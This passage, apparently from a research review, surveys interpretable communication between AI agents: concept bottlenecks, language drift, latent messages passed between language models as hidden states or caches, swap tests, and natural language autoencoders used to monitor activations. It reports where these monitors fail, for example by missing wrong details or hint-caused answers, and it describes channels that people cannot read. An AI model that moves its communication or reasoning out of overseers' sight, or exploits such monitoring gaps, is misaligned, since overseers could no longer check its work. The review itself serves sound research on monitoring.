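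The QR codes contained the same kind of information as the attribute lists, but no visible part of their black and white patterns corresponded to a single attribute. Agents trained on both stages found the targets 95% of the time using words that had little to do with the attributes. The words also matched the concepts less well for photographs of everyday scenes.

This method needs a person or program to decide which targets share a concept. Carmeli and colleagues also set the vocabulary size to the number of concepts in the data, and the message length to the number of concepts in a description. Even if the words matched the concepts perfectly, a person would need a dictionary to read the messages, because nothing in training determines which word stands for blue. For coloured shapes, that dictionary would have 17 entries.

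### Policies that pass through labelled concepts

A concept bottleneck removes the need for a dictionary by giving each unit a label in advance. The idea comes from image classification. In an agent, one part of the network estimates a list of labelled concepts from the observation, and another part chooses an action from those estimates. Training adds the error in the concepts to the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss:

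L = L_RL + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(cⱼ, ĉⱼ)

Here cⱼ is the true value of concept j, ĉⱼ is the agent's estimate, and λ is the weight on concept accuracy. The true values usually come from the simulator.

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used such policies in a game of tag, where one team of robots defends a location against another. The defenders had to estimate five concepts: whether an attacker was within tagging range, the attackers' strategy, which attacker to pursue, and each attacker's relative orientation and position. In the "hard" version, a defender's action depended only on these estimates. The "soft" version used the first three concepts plus a residual, a set of unlabelled units that could pass on other information. Training discouraged overlap between the residual and the concepts.

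In simulation with two robots per team, the hard version won 83% of games, the soft version 51% and an ordinary network 19%. Requiring labelled concepts did not reduce performance here, but Zabounidis and colleagues had designed the full set of concepts to be sufficient for the task.

### What happens when someone edits a concept

A person can overwrite an estimate and see how the agent's behaviour changes. If forcing "within range" to be true makes a defender tag more often, the policy uses that unit roughly as its label suggests. Zabounidis and colleagues found this effect. Defenders also moved left or right when the researchers set the estimate of the attackers' strategy to left or right, and the team won less often when they forced both defenders to pursue the same attacker.

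They also used edits to correct mistakes. When they moved the policies from simulation to real robots without further training, the estimates became much less accurate and the hard version's win rate fell to 25%. They then replaced some or all of the estimates with the true values:

| Concepts corrected in the hard version | Win rate, simulation | Win rate, real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
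| All five | 84% | 95% |
| Range, strategy and target | 84% | 20% |
| All except strategy | 81% | 60% |
| Orientation and position | 78% | 80% |

Correcting every concept nearly solved the problem, so most of the failure came from the estimates rather than from how the policy used them. But correcting only some concepts could do harm. In simulation, replacing the estimates of orientation and position with true values lowered the win rate from 83% to 78%. On the real robots, correcting orientation and position alone gave a win rate of 80%, but also correcting range and target gave 60%. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the extra corrections made the remaining estimates of strategy worse. A policy learns to act on estimates that are consistent with each other, so a mixture of true and mistaken values can be unlike its training data.

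Correcting all three labelled concepts did not help the soft version, whose win rate on real robots fell from 10% to 0%. Presumably the information about orientation and position was in the residual, where the researchers could not correct it. Each win rate on real robots comes from only 20 games, so this drop is a difference of two games, and the drop from 25% to 20% in the table is a difference of one. The rise from 25% to 95% is much too large to be due to chance.

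Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, edited agents' estimates to test whether they were coordinating at all. He trained pairs of agents in a simulated kitchen, where they earned a shared reward for cooking and delivering soup. He then replaced all of each agent's estimates about its partner with a fixed value. The reward collapsed for pairs that had divided up the work but did not fall for pairs that worked independently on opposite sides of the kitchen. He could also identify an agent that contributed nothing, because overwriting its estimates about itself made no difference to the team's reward.

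When Grupen edited one concept at a time in the coordinating pairs, only the partner's orientation mattered. The reward fell even when he substituted orientations that the agents had often encountered, so they weren't simply reacting to an unfamiliar value. He then trained new agents without orientation as a concept, and they came to rely mainly on whether the partner was carrying soup. Giving agents concepts that people understand therefore doesn't prevent them from using those concepts as shortcuts. Each team depended on a single cue and would probably fail with a partner who turned or carried things differently.

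A fall in reward after an edit can also be misleading. In another game, edits affected the rewards of two agents together, as if they were coordinating. Grupen traced this to a collision. One of the two had been following a third agent's movements, and when an edit disrupted this, it ran into the other agent in the pair.

Neither project had agents send their concepts to each other, although Grupen suggests it as future work. The design would be easy to adapt to communication. The sender would estimate labelled concepts from its observation, and the receiver would choose an action from the estimates it received. Editing a concept would then replace part of a message. This would test whether the receiver's action depends on that part, but not what the sender's estimate depends on.

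### A labelled unit can carry other information

The concept loss rewards a unit for predicting its concept, but it doesn't stop the unit from conveying other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that this leakage follows from how the method is defined. In their terms, training increases I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ), the information unit j carries about its concept, but doesn't limit I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information the unit carries about the input beyond that concept.

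Suppose positive values of a unit mean "circle", and the unit outputs 3 for circles on a light background and 5 for circles on a dark one. A standard concept loss converts these values into probabilities of 0.953 and 0.993 for "circle", with losses of 0.049 and 0.007. Both losses are small and the label is correct every time, but a receiver could also read the background from the same number. If knowing the background helps the agents win the game, training can favor this encoding despite the slightly higher loss.

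Almudévar and colleagues propose a penalty that pulls each unit towards a fixed value for each state of its concept, such as 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. In the example, the squared distance from the fixed value would be 0 for circles on a light background and 4 for circles on a dark one, so conveying the background would increase the penalty. They also add random noise to the units, which makes small differences in their values harder to use.

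They tested this on image classifiers, not on communicating agents. They measured leakage as the percentage of uncertainty about unlisted but useful features that the units removed, beyond what the concepts already revealed:

| Images | Leakage, standard bottleneck | Leakage, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, standard bottleneck | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
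| Computer-drawn scenes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

The task in the first two datasets was to name an object's shape, but the listed concepts reveal little about shape. The standard bottleneck still classified shape almost perfectly, so nearly all of its success came from leaked information. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to roughly what the concepts alone allow. But the penalty barely reduced leakage for the small photographs, so it is not yet reliable for natural images.

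Leakage also undermines edits, because overwriting a unit deletes any other information it carried. In some of the experiments, standard bottlenecks made more errors after the researchers corrected many of their concepts. Leakage might also have contributed to the drops in the game of tag, but Zabounidis and colleagues did not test for it. Grupen tested for it by replacing all estimates with the true values in a game where agents harvest fruit and clean a river. The reward fell very slightly, so his agents seem to have used little leaked information.

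A simpler defence is to round each concept's score to yes or no before sending it. If the receiver only gets "circle", the sender can't encode the background in whether the score is 3 or 5. The sender could still convey the background by sending a false label, but the concept loss penalises that.

### Pulling messages towards descriptions

A fixed list of yes-or-no concepts is a very limited language. LangGround, a method that Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead ties messages to whole descriptions. The agents send continuous vectors, as in ordinary emergent communication. During training, a separate language encoder converts a description of the sender's observation into a vector, and an extra loss pulls the message towards it. In outline, the loss is

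L = L_RL + λ · distance(m, E(d))

where m is the message, d is the description and E is the language encoder. A person can then interpret a message by finding the description with the nearest vector.

Messages are only loosely tied to the descriptions. A message has to be near the vector for the right description, but its exact position can carry other information, just as a concept unit can. The agents also never have to produce or understand a word.

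### Agents that write and read descriptions

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to exchange actual words. In their main game, four predators search a grid for two prey, and each predator sees only the 5 × 5 area around it. The vocabulary consists of "prey", "north", "south", "east", "west" and "center". An oracle, a set of hand-written rules, converts any observation into the correct description, such as "prey north". Four other games use similar vocabularies of up to eleven words, some of which include colours.

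At each time step, an agent proceeds as follows:

1. One part of the network encodes the observation, and another selects the information to communicate.
2. A decoder turns this information into words, which go to all the agents.
3. A language encoder converts the combined messages into a vector.
4. The agent chooses an action based on its observation and this vector.

Two losses teach the language while the agents learn the game. The captioning loss trains an agent to write. For a description with words t₁, t₂ and so on, it is

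−Σₖ log p(tₖ | observation, earlier words)

so it falls as the agent gives the oracle's words a higher probability. The contrastive loss trains the agent to read. It makes the vector for a description similar to the vector for the observations it describes, and dissimilar to the vectors for other observations. Toquebiau and colleagues add these to the two usual reinforcement-learning losses, one for the choice of actions and one for predicting future reward. They divide each loss by its own most recent value, so that all four contribute about equally.

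They compared these agents with four other kinds. The first could not communicate, and the second exchanged continuous vectors trained only through the reward. The third added an autoencoder loss, similar to Lin and colleagues', to make its vectors informative about the observation. The fourth was their own version of LangGround, so its results do not directly test the original.

Across seven training runs per method, the agents that used words reached the highest final performance in all five games and learned fastest in three. Their messages averaged 1.19 words, while the other agents that could communicate sent two or four real numbers. The version of LangGround was usually second best, but in a game where two agents had to find landmarks of the same colour, it did no better than agents that couldn't communicate.

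Part of this advantage comes from learning the language, even without communicating. In the predator game, agents that learned the language but never sent a message did better than agents that neither learned it nor sent messages. Similarly, when all messages came from the oracle, agents did better if they had also trained on the language losses. Learning to describe an observation evidently helped them pick out what mattered in it. The messages also helped, and agents that wrote their own did about as well as agents that sent the oracle's perfect descriptions. Agents that sent each other their raw observations did worse than those that sent descriptions, even though the observations contained more information.

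### New partners and human messages

A shared vocabulary should help agents that have not trained together. Toquebiau and colleagues tested this in the predator game by assembling teams of four from separately trained groups. The teams ranged from four agents that had all trained together to four that had each trained in a different group. Agents with words had the highest success rate in every combination, and their success fell only moderately as the teams became more mixed, while it fell clearly for agents with learned vectors. Success fell about as much for the version of LangGround as for agents without any link to language, which suggests that training vectors to be closer to descriptions did not give separate groups a common code.

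Even the agents with words lost some performance, although the same oracle had taught all of them. Toquebiau and colleagues point out that strangers may also differ in how they coordinate their actions. For example, a predator may interpret "prey north" correctly but move as if its partner will approach from the other side.

There is much less evidence about human interaction, because no person played with the agents. The researchers placed a trained team in an empty grid, inserted messages such as "prey north", and measured how much more often the agents chose each action than without a message. The agents generally moved towards the announced prey. The effect was less clear for "west", because these agents already tended to go left when they received no message. The test shows positive listening to human words in one trained team, but not how well people and agents would work together over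 a whole game. Karten and colleagues did measure that, though with symbols that people first had to learn.

### Words can drift from their meanings

An agent that starts with human words may not keep using them as people do. Lee, Cho and Kiela showed this in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019). They first trained one agent to translate French into English and another to translate English into German. They then rewarded the pair only for good German translations of French sentences. The English in between now served only to pass information from one agent to the other, and it drifted away from ordinary English.

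The reward does not prevent this, nor does it stop agents from swapping symbols. Lee and colleagues found that penalizing improbable English preserved the grammar, but a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning. They got the best results by also requiring the English to match a picture of what the sentence described.

A similar problem appeared more recently in the QR-code experiment by Carmeli and colleagues, where further training on combinations made the agents more successful but weakened the match between words and concepts. The match survived on the other datasets, probably because the concepts remained a good way to solve the task.

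Another approach is to change when agents learn from human data. *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2020) compared different orders of training. Agents did better when they learned from human data first and then practised with each other than when they invented a code first and learned the human language afterwards. Lowe and colleagues also examined schedules that return to human data between periods of practice, which can correct drift before it accumulates.

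Toquebiau and colleagues go further and keep the captioning loss throughout training. Swapping "north" and "south" would then raise this loss for every description that contains either word. Their reward-based losses train actions and reward predictions, while the captioning loss trains word choice, so agents have little incentive to adapt the words to the game. This protection requires correct descriptions of the situations that arise during training. The oracle can supply unlimited descriptions of a simple grid, but human descriptions of real scenes are expensive.

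### Who chooses the vocabulary

Designers also have to decide which concepts or words the agents need, and a bad choice can hurt performance. When Zabounidis and colleagues trained the hard version without orientation and position, its win rate in simulation fell from 83% to 23%. Toquebiau and colleagues recommend that the language describe only what is important for the task, but designers may not know this in advance. Their predators can report that a prey is in the north, but have no words to say that it is moving or that another predator is in the way.

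Designers can add a residual, an unlabelled channel for whatever the list of concepts leaves out. In the game of tag, this raised the win rate from 23% to 51% when orientation and position were missing from the list, but people can neither read nor correct what the channel carries. Almudévar and colleagues suggest a more orderly version, which puts useful information outside the concepts in a separate unit and applies the penalty to all the others. People would then at least know which part of a message they could not interpret. If agents did much worse without that part, the designers would know that their vocabulary was incomplete. Grupen proposes learning the concepts automatically, but somebody would then have to check that people understand them, which again means decoding a finished protocol.

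Human labels do not guarantee that a sender uses the right feature, either. In the earlier example with circles and squares, a captioning loss would favour shape over brightness because brightness does not always match shape. But if cows always stand on grass, a sender could learn to output "cow" whenever it detects grass, and its output would match every caption in the training data.

A familiar word may even make this mistake harder to notice, because people will assume that "cow" refers to the animal. The experiments with bottlenecks and words largely avoided the problem by using simple simulated worlds where a program could compute every label exactly.

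## Language models that exchange internal states or learned explanations

Language models learn human words before they work together, so nobody has to teach them a shared vocabulary. They can write to each other in English, which a person can read. Some developers now have them send latent messages instead, which consist of the continuous internal states that a model computes before choosing a word.

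### What the models send instead of words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and draws one. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of 18 works on latent messages, sorts most of them by which of these intermediate results the sender passes on:

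| State | What it is | What the receiver does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input | reads it like an ordinary token |
| Hidden state | a layer's output for one token, which also reflects the earlier text | adds it to its input or to its own hidden states |
| Key-value cache | for every token and layer, the numbers that later tokens use to look back at that token | continues as if it had read the sender's text itself |

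In one embedding method, the sender sends a probability-weighted average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. This average is much like the blend of symbols in the Gumbel-softmax method, except that the agents also use it after training.

Developers have two main reasons to skip words. The first is time, because the sender has to generate a written message one token at a time and the receiver then has to process it again. The other is detail. One token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it has room for more than 40,000, including information about the words the model nearly chose. Liu cautions that a state with more room doesn't necessarily give the receiver more useful information. Sending it may not save time either. A latent message is faster only if

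time saved > setup time + S/B + time to convert the states + time to insert them

where S is the size of the message and B is the speed of the connection. A key-value cache grows with the length of the text and the number of layers, so sending one over a slow network can take longer than writing a sentence.

People cannot read these messages without special tools, and the receiver usually has to be the same model as the sender or a closely related one. Liu therefore recommends that agents use words when people need to review what they are doing, and suggests combining a short readable statement with a latent message when people need both oversight and detail.

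### A receiver that has to learn to listen

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Interlat, a system in which one agent sends hidden states to another. The sender writes a plan for a household task in a text-based simulation, and the system records the last layer's hidden state just before each word of the plan. The receiver gets these states through a small trainable adapter and then has up to 20 steps to complete the task.

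Du and colleagues trained the receiver with two losses in addition to the usual one for correct actions. The first rewards the receiver for responding differently to the right message than to a message from another task. Without it, the receiver learned to ignore the messages and rely on the task description, much like the small agents that never start to communicate. The second loss keeps the receiver's responses close to those it would give after reading the plan in words. This stops it from earning the first reward by producing odd words unrelated to the task.

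With a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters, the success rates were:

| What the receiver had | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states from the plan | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Hidden states from another task's plan | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Separate model trained on written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% |
| Separate model trained without plans | 65.7% | 62.7% |

A message from another task was no better than no message, so the receiver used the content of the messages. The benefit is smaller than it appears in the first three rows, however, because a receiver trained with messages may do badly without them. Hidden states raised success by about three points on familiar tasks and by half a point on new ones, compared with the model trained on written plans.

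Du and colleagues cut the message to eight hidden states, which reduced the time to produce it by a factor of about 24, from 9.19 seconds to 0.39. A sender they trained to write such short messages needed only 0.20 seconds. With messages this short, the receiver succeeded in 66.4% of familiar tasks but only 60.5% of new ones, which is no better than with no message.

### Splitting a gain into two parts

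Most developers of latent messages report that accuracy rises when they add the channel, but that doesn't show that the receiver uses what the sender found out. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by replacing the message just before it reached the receiver, while keeping everything else the same. They compared four settings:

1. The receiver gets no message.
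2. It gets a message that the sender produced for another problem in the same test, of roughly the same length.
3. It gets a message that it produced itself, with the same amount of computation as the sender would have used.
4. It gets the message that the sender produced for the current problem.

The change in accuracy from adding the channel then splits exactly into two parts. If A is accuracy in each setting,

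A(current) − A(none) = [A(other) − A(none)] + [A(current) − A(other)]

The first bracket is the effect that remains when the message is about the wrong problem. The second is the effect of content specific to this problem.

Zhang and Emu applied this to LatentMAS, a system in which the sender and receiver are copies of one model and the sender's key-value cache goes in front of the receiver's own. They used two sizes of the Qwen3 model and three tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and ARC-C (multiple-choice science). All effects are in percentage points:

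| Model and test | Problems × runs | Overall effect | Kept by another problem's message | Due to this problem's content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| 4B, ARC-C | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| 8B, ARC-C | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

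On GSM8K, the channel seemed to have almost no net effect on the 4B model's accuracy. A message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by about six points, and using the right problem's message recovered about five of those points. On MATH-500, the same model gained 15 points, but more than half of that gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The receiver may have benefited from having any well-formed message, or from something that competition problems have in common.

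The samples are too small to support strong conclusions about any single row. The 15-point gain is a net difference of nine problems out of 60, and the larger model's 10-point gain is four out of 40. The 95% interval for the 6.67 points due to content runs from 0.42 to 12.50. For the 4B model on GSM8K, the intervals for both parts exclude zero, but both estimates change sign for the 8B model. None of the intervals Zhang and Emu plotted for the content effect is narrow enough to show that the effect is negligible.

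Giving the receiver a message it generated itself tests whether a second agent is needed. On GSM8K, the 4B receiver scored two points higher with its own message than with the sender's, although the interval includes zero. On MATH-500, the 8B receiver scored 10 points higher with the sender's message than with its own (interval 2.5 to 20). The sender's message also gave a 10-point gain over no message, so the receiver's own message did not help it on average.

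Zhang and Emu also adapted the older measures of positive signalling and positive listening. They measured how much a message changed the probabilities of the receiver's first token, and found that this predicted accuracy poorly. Some runs on MATH-500 improved although these probabilities hardly changed, and large changes on the other tests did not reliably improve accuracy. Rewarding messages for their influence on the receiver would therefore be a poor way to make them useful here too.

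### When the receiver cannot solve the problem alone

Without a message, the receiver in a discrimination game can only guess, but a large language model can often solve the problem itself, so the message adds little. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, separated these cases in a larger audit with 500 problems per run.

They first used standard tests, with five runs each. On GSM8K, the 8B model was right 93.68% of the time whether it received the correct message or one from another problem. For the 4B model, the correct message raised accuracy by 1.52 points, much less than the 5.17 that Zhang and Emu had estimated from a smaller sample with different problems and settings. In all seven tests of Qwen3 models, the effect of content was smaller than 2.8 points, the average gain over text that LatentMAS's developers had reported.

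How much a message's content seems to help depends on what replaces the message in the comparison. On a medical test, the receiver's score fell 14.7 points when the message was replaced with zeros, but only 0.4 points when it was replaced with another problem's message. Almost all of the gain therefore came from having a well-formed message, but a researcher who had tested only the zeros would have attributed it to the content.

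Cheng and colleagues then gave the sender information that the receiver could not work out. The sender saw four made-up facts, each linking a nonsense name to a nonsense code word, and the receiver had to choose which of the four names went with a given word. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They ran this test on LatentMAS and two other systems, with a Qwen3-8B receiver:

| System | What the sender passes on | Right message | Another example's message | Message with irrelevant facts |
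|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | the whole cache | 100% | 11% | 24% |
| KVComm | 11 of 36 layers of the cache | 32% | 23% | 24% |
| C2C | a cache translated from a different model | 23% | 23% | 21% |

LatentMAS can transmit private facts perfectly, even though its messages made almost no difference on the standard tests. C2C transmitted nothing detectable, though this may depend on the kind of fact. Cheng and colleagues do not conclude from this result that C2C's published gains are false.

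The 11% in the first row is below chance because the receiver relied on the wrong message. In about 64% of these rounds, its answer matched the correct answer to the other example, compared with 21 to 23% for messages with irrelevant facts. This is strong evidence that the receiver used the messages, but it doesn't show what they conveyed. The sender also processed the question, so it may have sent an answer such as "B" instead of the four facts.

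### Swapping messages between diffusion models

In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on diffusion language models, which start with a partly blank answer and revise all of it over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The sender compresses its state during this process into four vectors of 128 numbers each, which the receiver uses while revising its own answer.

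The agents attempted three tasks. In the first, each agent held some of the facts in a short chain, and the receiver had to follow the chain to the end. In the second, one agent knew which of ten codes to look up and the other held the table of codes, so they had to exchange a request and a reply. The third used QASC, a set of science questions that each have eight possible answers and require two facts, and each agent got one of the facts.

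| Task | No message | Right message | Another example's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Request and reply | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

In the first two tasks, the researchers also changed one fact on the sender's side and left the receiver's input unchanged. In the chain task, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and gave the answer that followed from the new fact in 72.9%. In the request-and-reply task, its answer followed from the new fact every time.

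The results on the science questions are harder to interpret. The receiver scored 34 points higher with the right message than with the wrong one, but only 8.2 of those points are an improvement over no message. The other 25.8 are the amount by which the wrong message lowered the score. The training may explain this drop, because it first taught the sender's encoder to preserve the label of the correct answer, and the swapped messages always came from questions with a different label. The receiver may therefore have learned to follow an answer label rather than a scientific fact. Researchers could test this by reordering the answer options for the receiver alone. The receiver would still choose the right option if the message conveyed the fact, but not if it conveyed the label.

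Timing also mattered. On the science questions, one exchange just before the decision gave 87.8%, compared with 80.8% for four exchanges spread over the process. On the request-and-reply task, one late exchange gave only 10.8%, because the second agent received the request too late to look up the code.

### Describing an activation in English

Swapping tests show whether the content of a latent message matters, but they do not translate it. A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) is designed to translate a single activation, the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model being monitored. The verbaliser takes the activation as input and generates a short explanation in English. The reconstructor then predicts the activation from that explanation alone.

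Both models first learn from explanations that another language model wrote. They then train together to reduce

1 − cos(ĥ, h)

where h is the real activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The loss is 0 if the two vectors point the same way. This is a reconstruction game whose messages happen to be English text, with the verbaliser as sender and the reconstructor as receiver. The relabelling argument applies to it too, so a good reconstruction cannot guarantee that the words mean what a person would take them to mean.

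An NLA's reconstruction score may be a poor measure of whether its explanations are true. Denamganaï describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one NLA on implausible explanations and another on ordinary ones. After training, their reconstructions accounted for 68% and 70% of the variation in the activations. But a language model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims to be plausible, and only 7.6% of the second's.

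### The right conversation but the wrong details

Denamganaï tested whether the explanations help someone tell a true description from a false one. The test used released NLAs for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and about 95 real conversations for each. A language model read each conversation and wrote short, true descriptions of, for example, its topic or the user's request. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each description by changing one or two claims. One changed a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one.

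Several monitors then ranked the true account against the rivals. A monitor can sometimes spot the true account without any evidence, because all the rivals are edits of it. Denamganaï therefore also gave each monitor evidence from the wrong conversation and used the result as a floor. The gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

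A language model that read Qwen's explanations ranked the true account above 61.5% of the rivals. The floor was 56.3%, so the model gained 5.2 of a possible 43.7 percentage points, or 12%.

When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, the explanations worked well. Most of the monitors that read Qwen's explanations or activations had gains of 58 to 74%. Against close rivals, the gains for Qwen were much lower:

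| Monitor | Evidence | Original wording | True account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model | explanation | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's own reconstructor | explanation | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's reconstructor | explanation | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Simple linear probe | activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The language model gained about 25% from Gemma's explanations, which is better but still far less than it gained from the transcript. For Qwen, the two reconstructors and the probe no longer had gains distinguishable from zero after the paraphrase, so they had probably relied on the wording of the true account. The result for the transcript was near-perfect partly because a judge that read the transcript had already removed doubtful rivals. But a small model that only checks whether one text implies another also gained 63% from the transcript, so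 the differences weren't hard to find.

The training loss may explain the missing details. Suppose that replacing "trademark" with "copyright" throughout a conversation produces an activation whose cosine with the original is 0.99. An explanation with the wrong word could then have a loss of only 0.01. The loss compares the reconstruction with one activation and never penalises an explanation for fitting a close alternative. This agrees with Ben Zion and colleagues' theorem, in which reconstruction leads agents to group similar inputs under one message. Denamganaï conjectures that the loss causes the failure but has not proved it.

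Another possible cause is a private convention between the verbaliser and the reconstructor. If Qwen's pair had one, Qwen's own reconstructor should do better on Qwen's explanations than Gemma's reconstructor, which never trained with Qwen's verbaliser. It showed no such advantage with the original wording, where the difference in gain was −0.3 points (interval −7.4 to 6.8). Gemma's own reconstructor did have a 12.2-point advantage on Gemma's explanations, so that pair may share some conventions, but the advantage reversed when the true account was reworded. Private conventions therefore do not explain why both NLAs did so badly against close rivals.

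### A cause that the transcript does not reveal

An NLA's explanation would be more valuable if it revealed something about the model's own processing than if it gave the topic of a conversation, which anyone can learn from the transcript. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question.

In one version, the prompt mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured an option. If the model chose that option with the hint but not without it, the hint had caused the answer. In a comparison case, the same hint pointed to the option the model would have chosen anyway. The transcripts from the two cases look alike and can only be told apart by running the model without the hint.

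The activation contained some of this information. A linear probe separated the two cases with scores of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where chance is 0.5. Part of this separation could come from information about which answers are correct, since hints that change an answer usually point to a wrong option. But on one set of questions where all the hints pointed to wrong options, the probe for Qwen still scored 0.84.

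The explanations described the question and its topic but never mentioned a hint in any of the 465 cases for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma. No monitor that read them gained more than 8%. All the explanations came from the position just before the answer, so explanations from other points in the prompt might have mentioned the hint.

Two other methods for turning activations into text did no better. One lists the words an activation would most directly lead to, and the other uses a model trained to answer questions about activations. Denamganaï gave that model only one general request, to describe the text, so it might do better with specific questions.

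*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift by Anthropic's interpretability team towards safety work that can help within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that written reasoning will become a poorer guide to what models do as they do more of their thinking without putting it into words. For example, the team found that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring based on models' activations.

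### What changes when agents start from human language

Small agents develop private conventions easily because their symbols have no meaning at first. For a language model, "trademark" and "copyright" already have different meanings, which training would have to undo before the model could swap the words. The drift in the French–English–German translation game showed that the reward still permits such a swap, but the existing meanings make it less likely. This may be why a reconstructor from another model family worked about as well on Qwen's explanations as Qwen's own reconstructor did.

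Copies of one model encode information in their internal states in the same way from the start. In LatentMAS, the receiver can therefore use the sender's cache without joint training, whereas two small agents with identical designs but different starting weights would have to learn each other's code. A new agent's ability to use such a latent message thus depends mostly on which model it is, and much less on which agents it has trained with.

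This advantage shrinks when designers add new trainable parts. The four vectors in Gazzaev and colleagues' system had no meaning before training, and in early tests an adapter trained on one task brought no detectable benefit on others. Interlat's full-length messages are the states from which the sender generated its plan, so the sender's output layer could turn them back into likely words. Its shortened messages come from a model that learned to produce the eight states that best helped the receiver, and they have no corresponding written plan.

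Other problems from the small games remain. Lowe and colleagues found that agents sent informative messages that their partners had no use for, and the messages on standard mathematics tests seem similar. A language model may also pass on an answer label instead of the fact its designers wanted, just as a small agent may describe brightness instead of shape. The swapping tests would count both as successful communication, because the information comes from the current problem and the receiver uses it.
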